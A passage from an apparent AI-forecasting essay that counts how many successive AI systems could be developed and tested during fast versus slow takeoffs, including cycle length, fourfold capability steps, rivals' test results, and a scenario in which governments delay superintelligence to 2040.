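The total is still 3 when systems are counted by level of ability. The rivals' results also arrive too late to help the leader much. Even the closest rival doesn't finish testing its first system until seven months into the leader's takeoff, one month before the leader finishes testing its second. If the leader shared its test results, the rivals could learn more from them than the leader could learn from the rivals' results.

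Rivals might train more models than this example assumes. In theory, a company that can copy the leader's methods needs fewer experiments and can spend more of its research compute on training. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Only MiniMax's spending fit the pattern, and Epoch AI considered the evidence inconclusive because it had only three companies to compare.

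In a slow takeoff, unlike a fast one, step size and total distance matter more than cycle length. Ten years allows 30 four-month cycles, but the count is limited to 22 fourfold steps. Shortening the cycle to one month, which raised the count from 3 to 13 in the fast takeoff, would therefore add nothing. Twofold steps would raise the count to 30, and hundredfold steps would reduce it to 6. A takeoff of only four orders of magnitude would contain 7 fourfold steps however long it lasted.

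This affects what a deliberate slowdown can achieve. In *AI 2040*, which describes a course the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If a 13-month takeoff became a ten-year one, the number of systems would rise from 3 to 22. The last few years of the delay would add no fourfold steps, but developers would have more than five months for each system instead of four. They could use the extra time for slower tests, or release smaller improvements and test more often.
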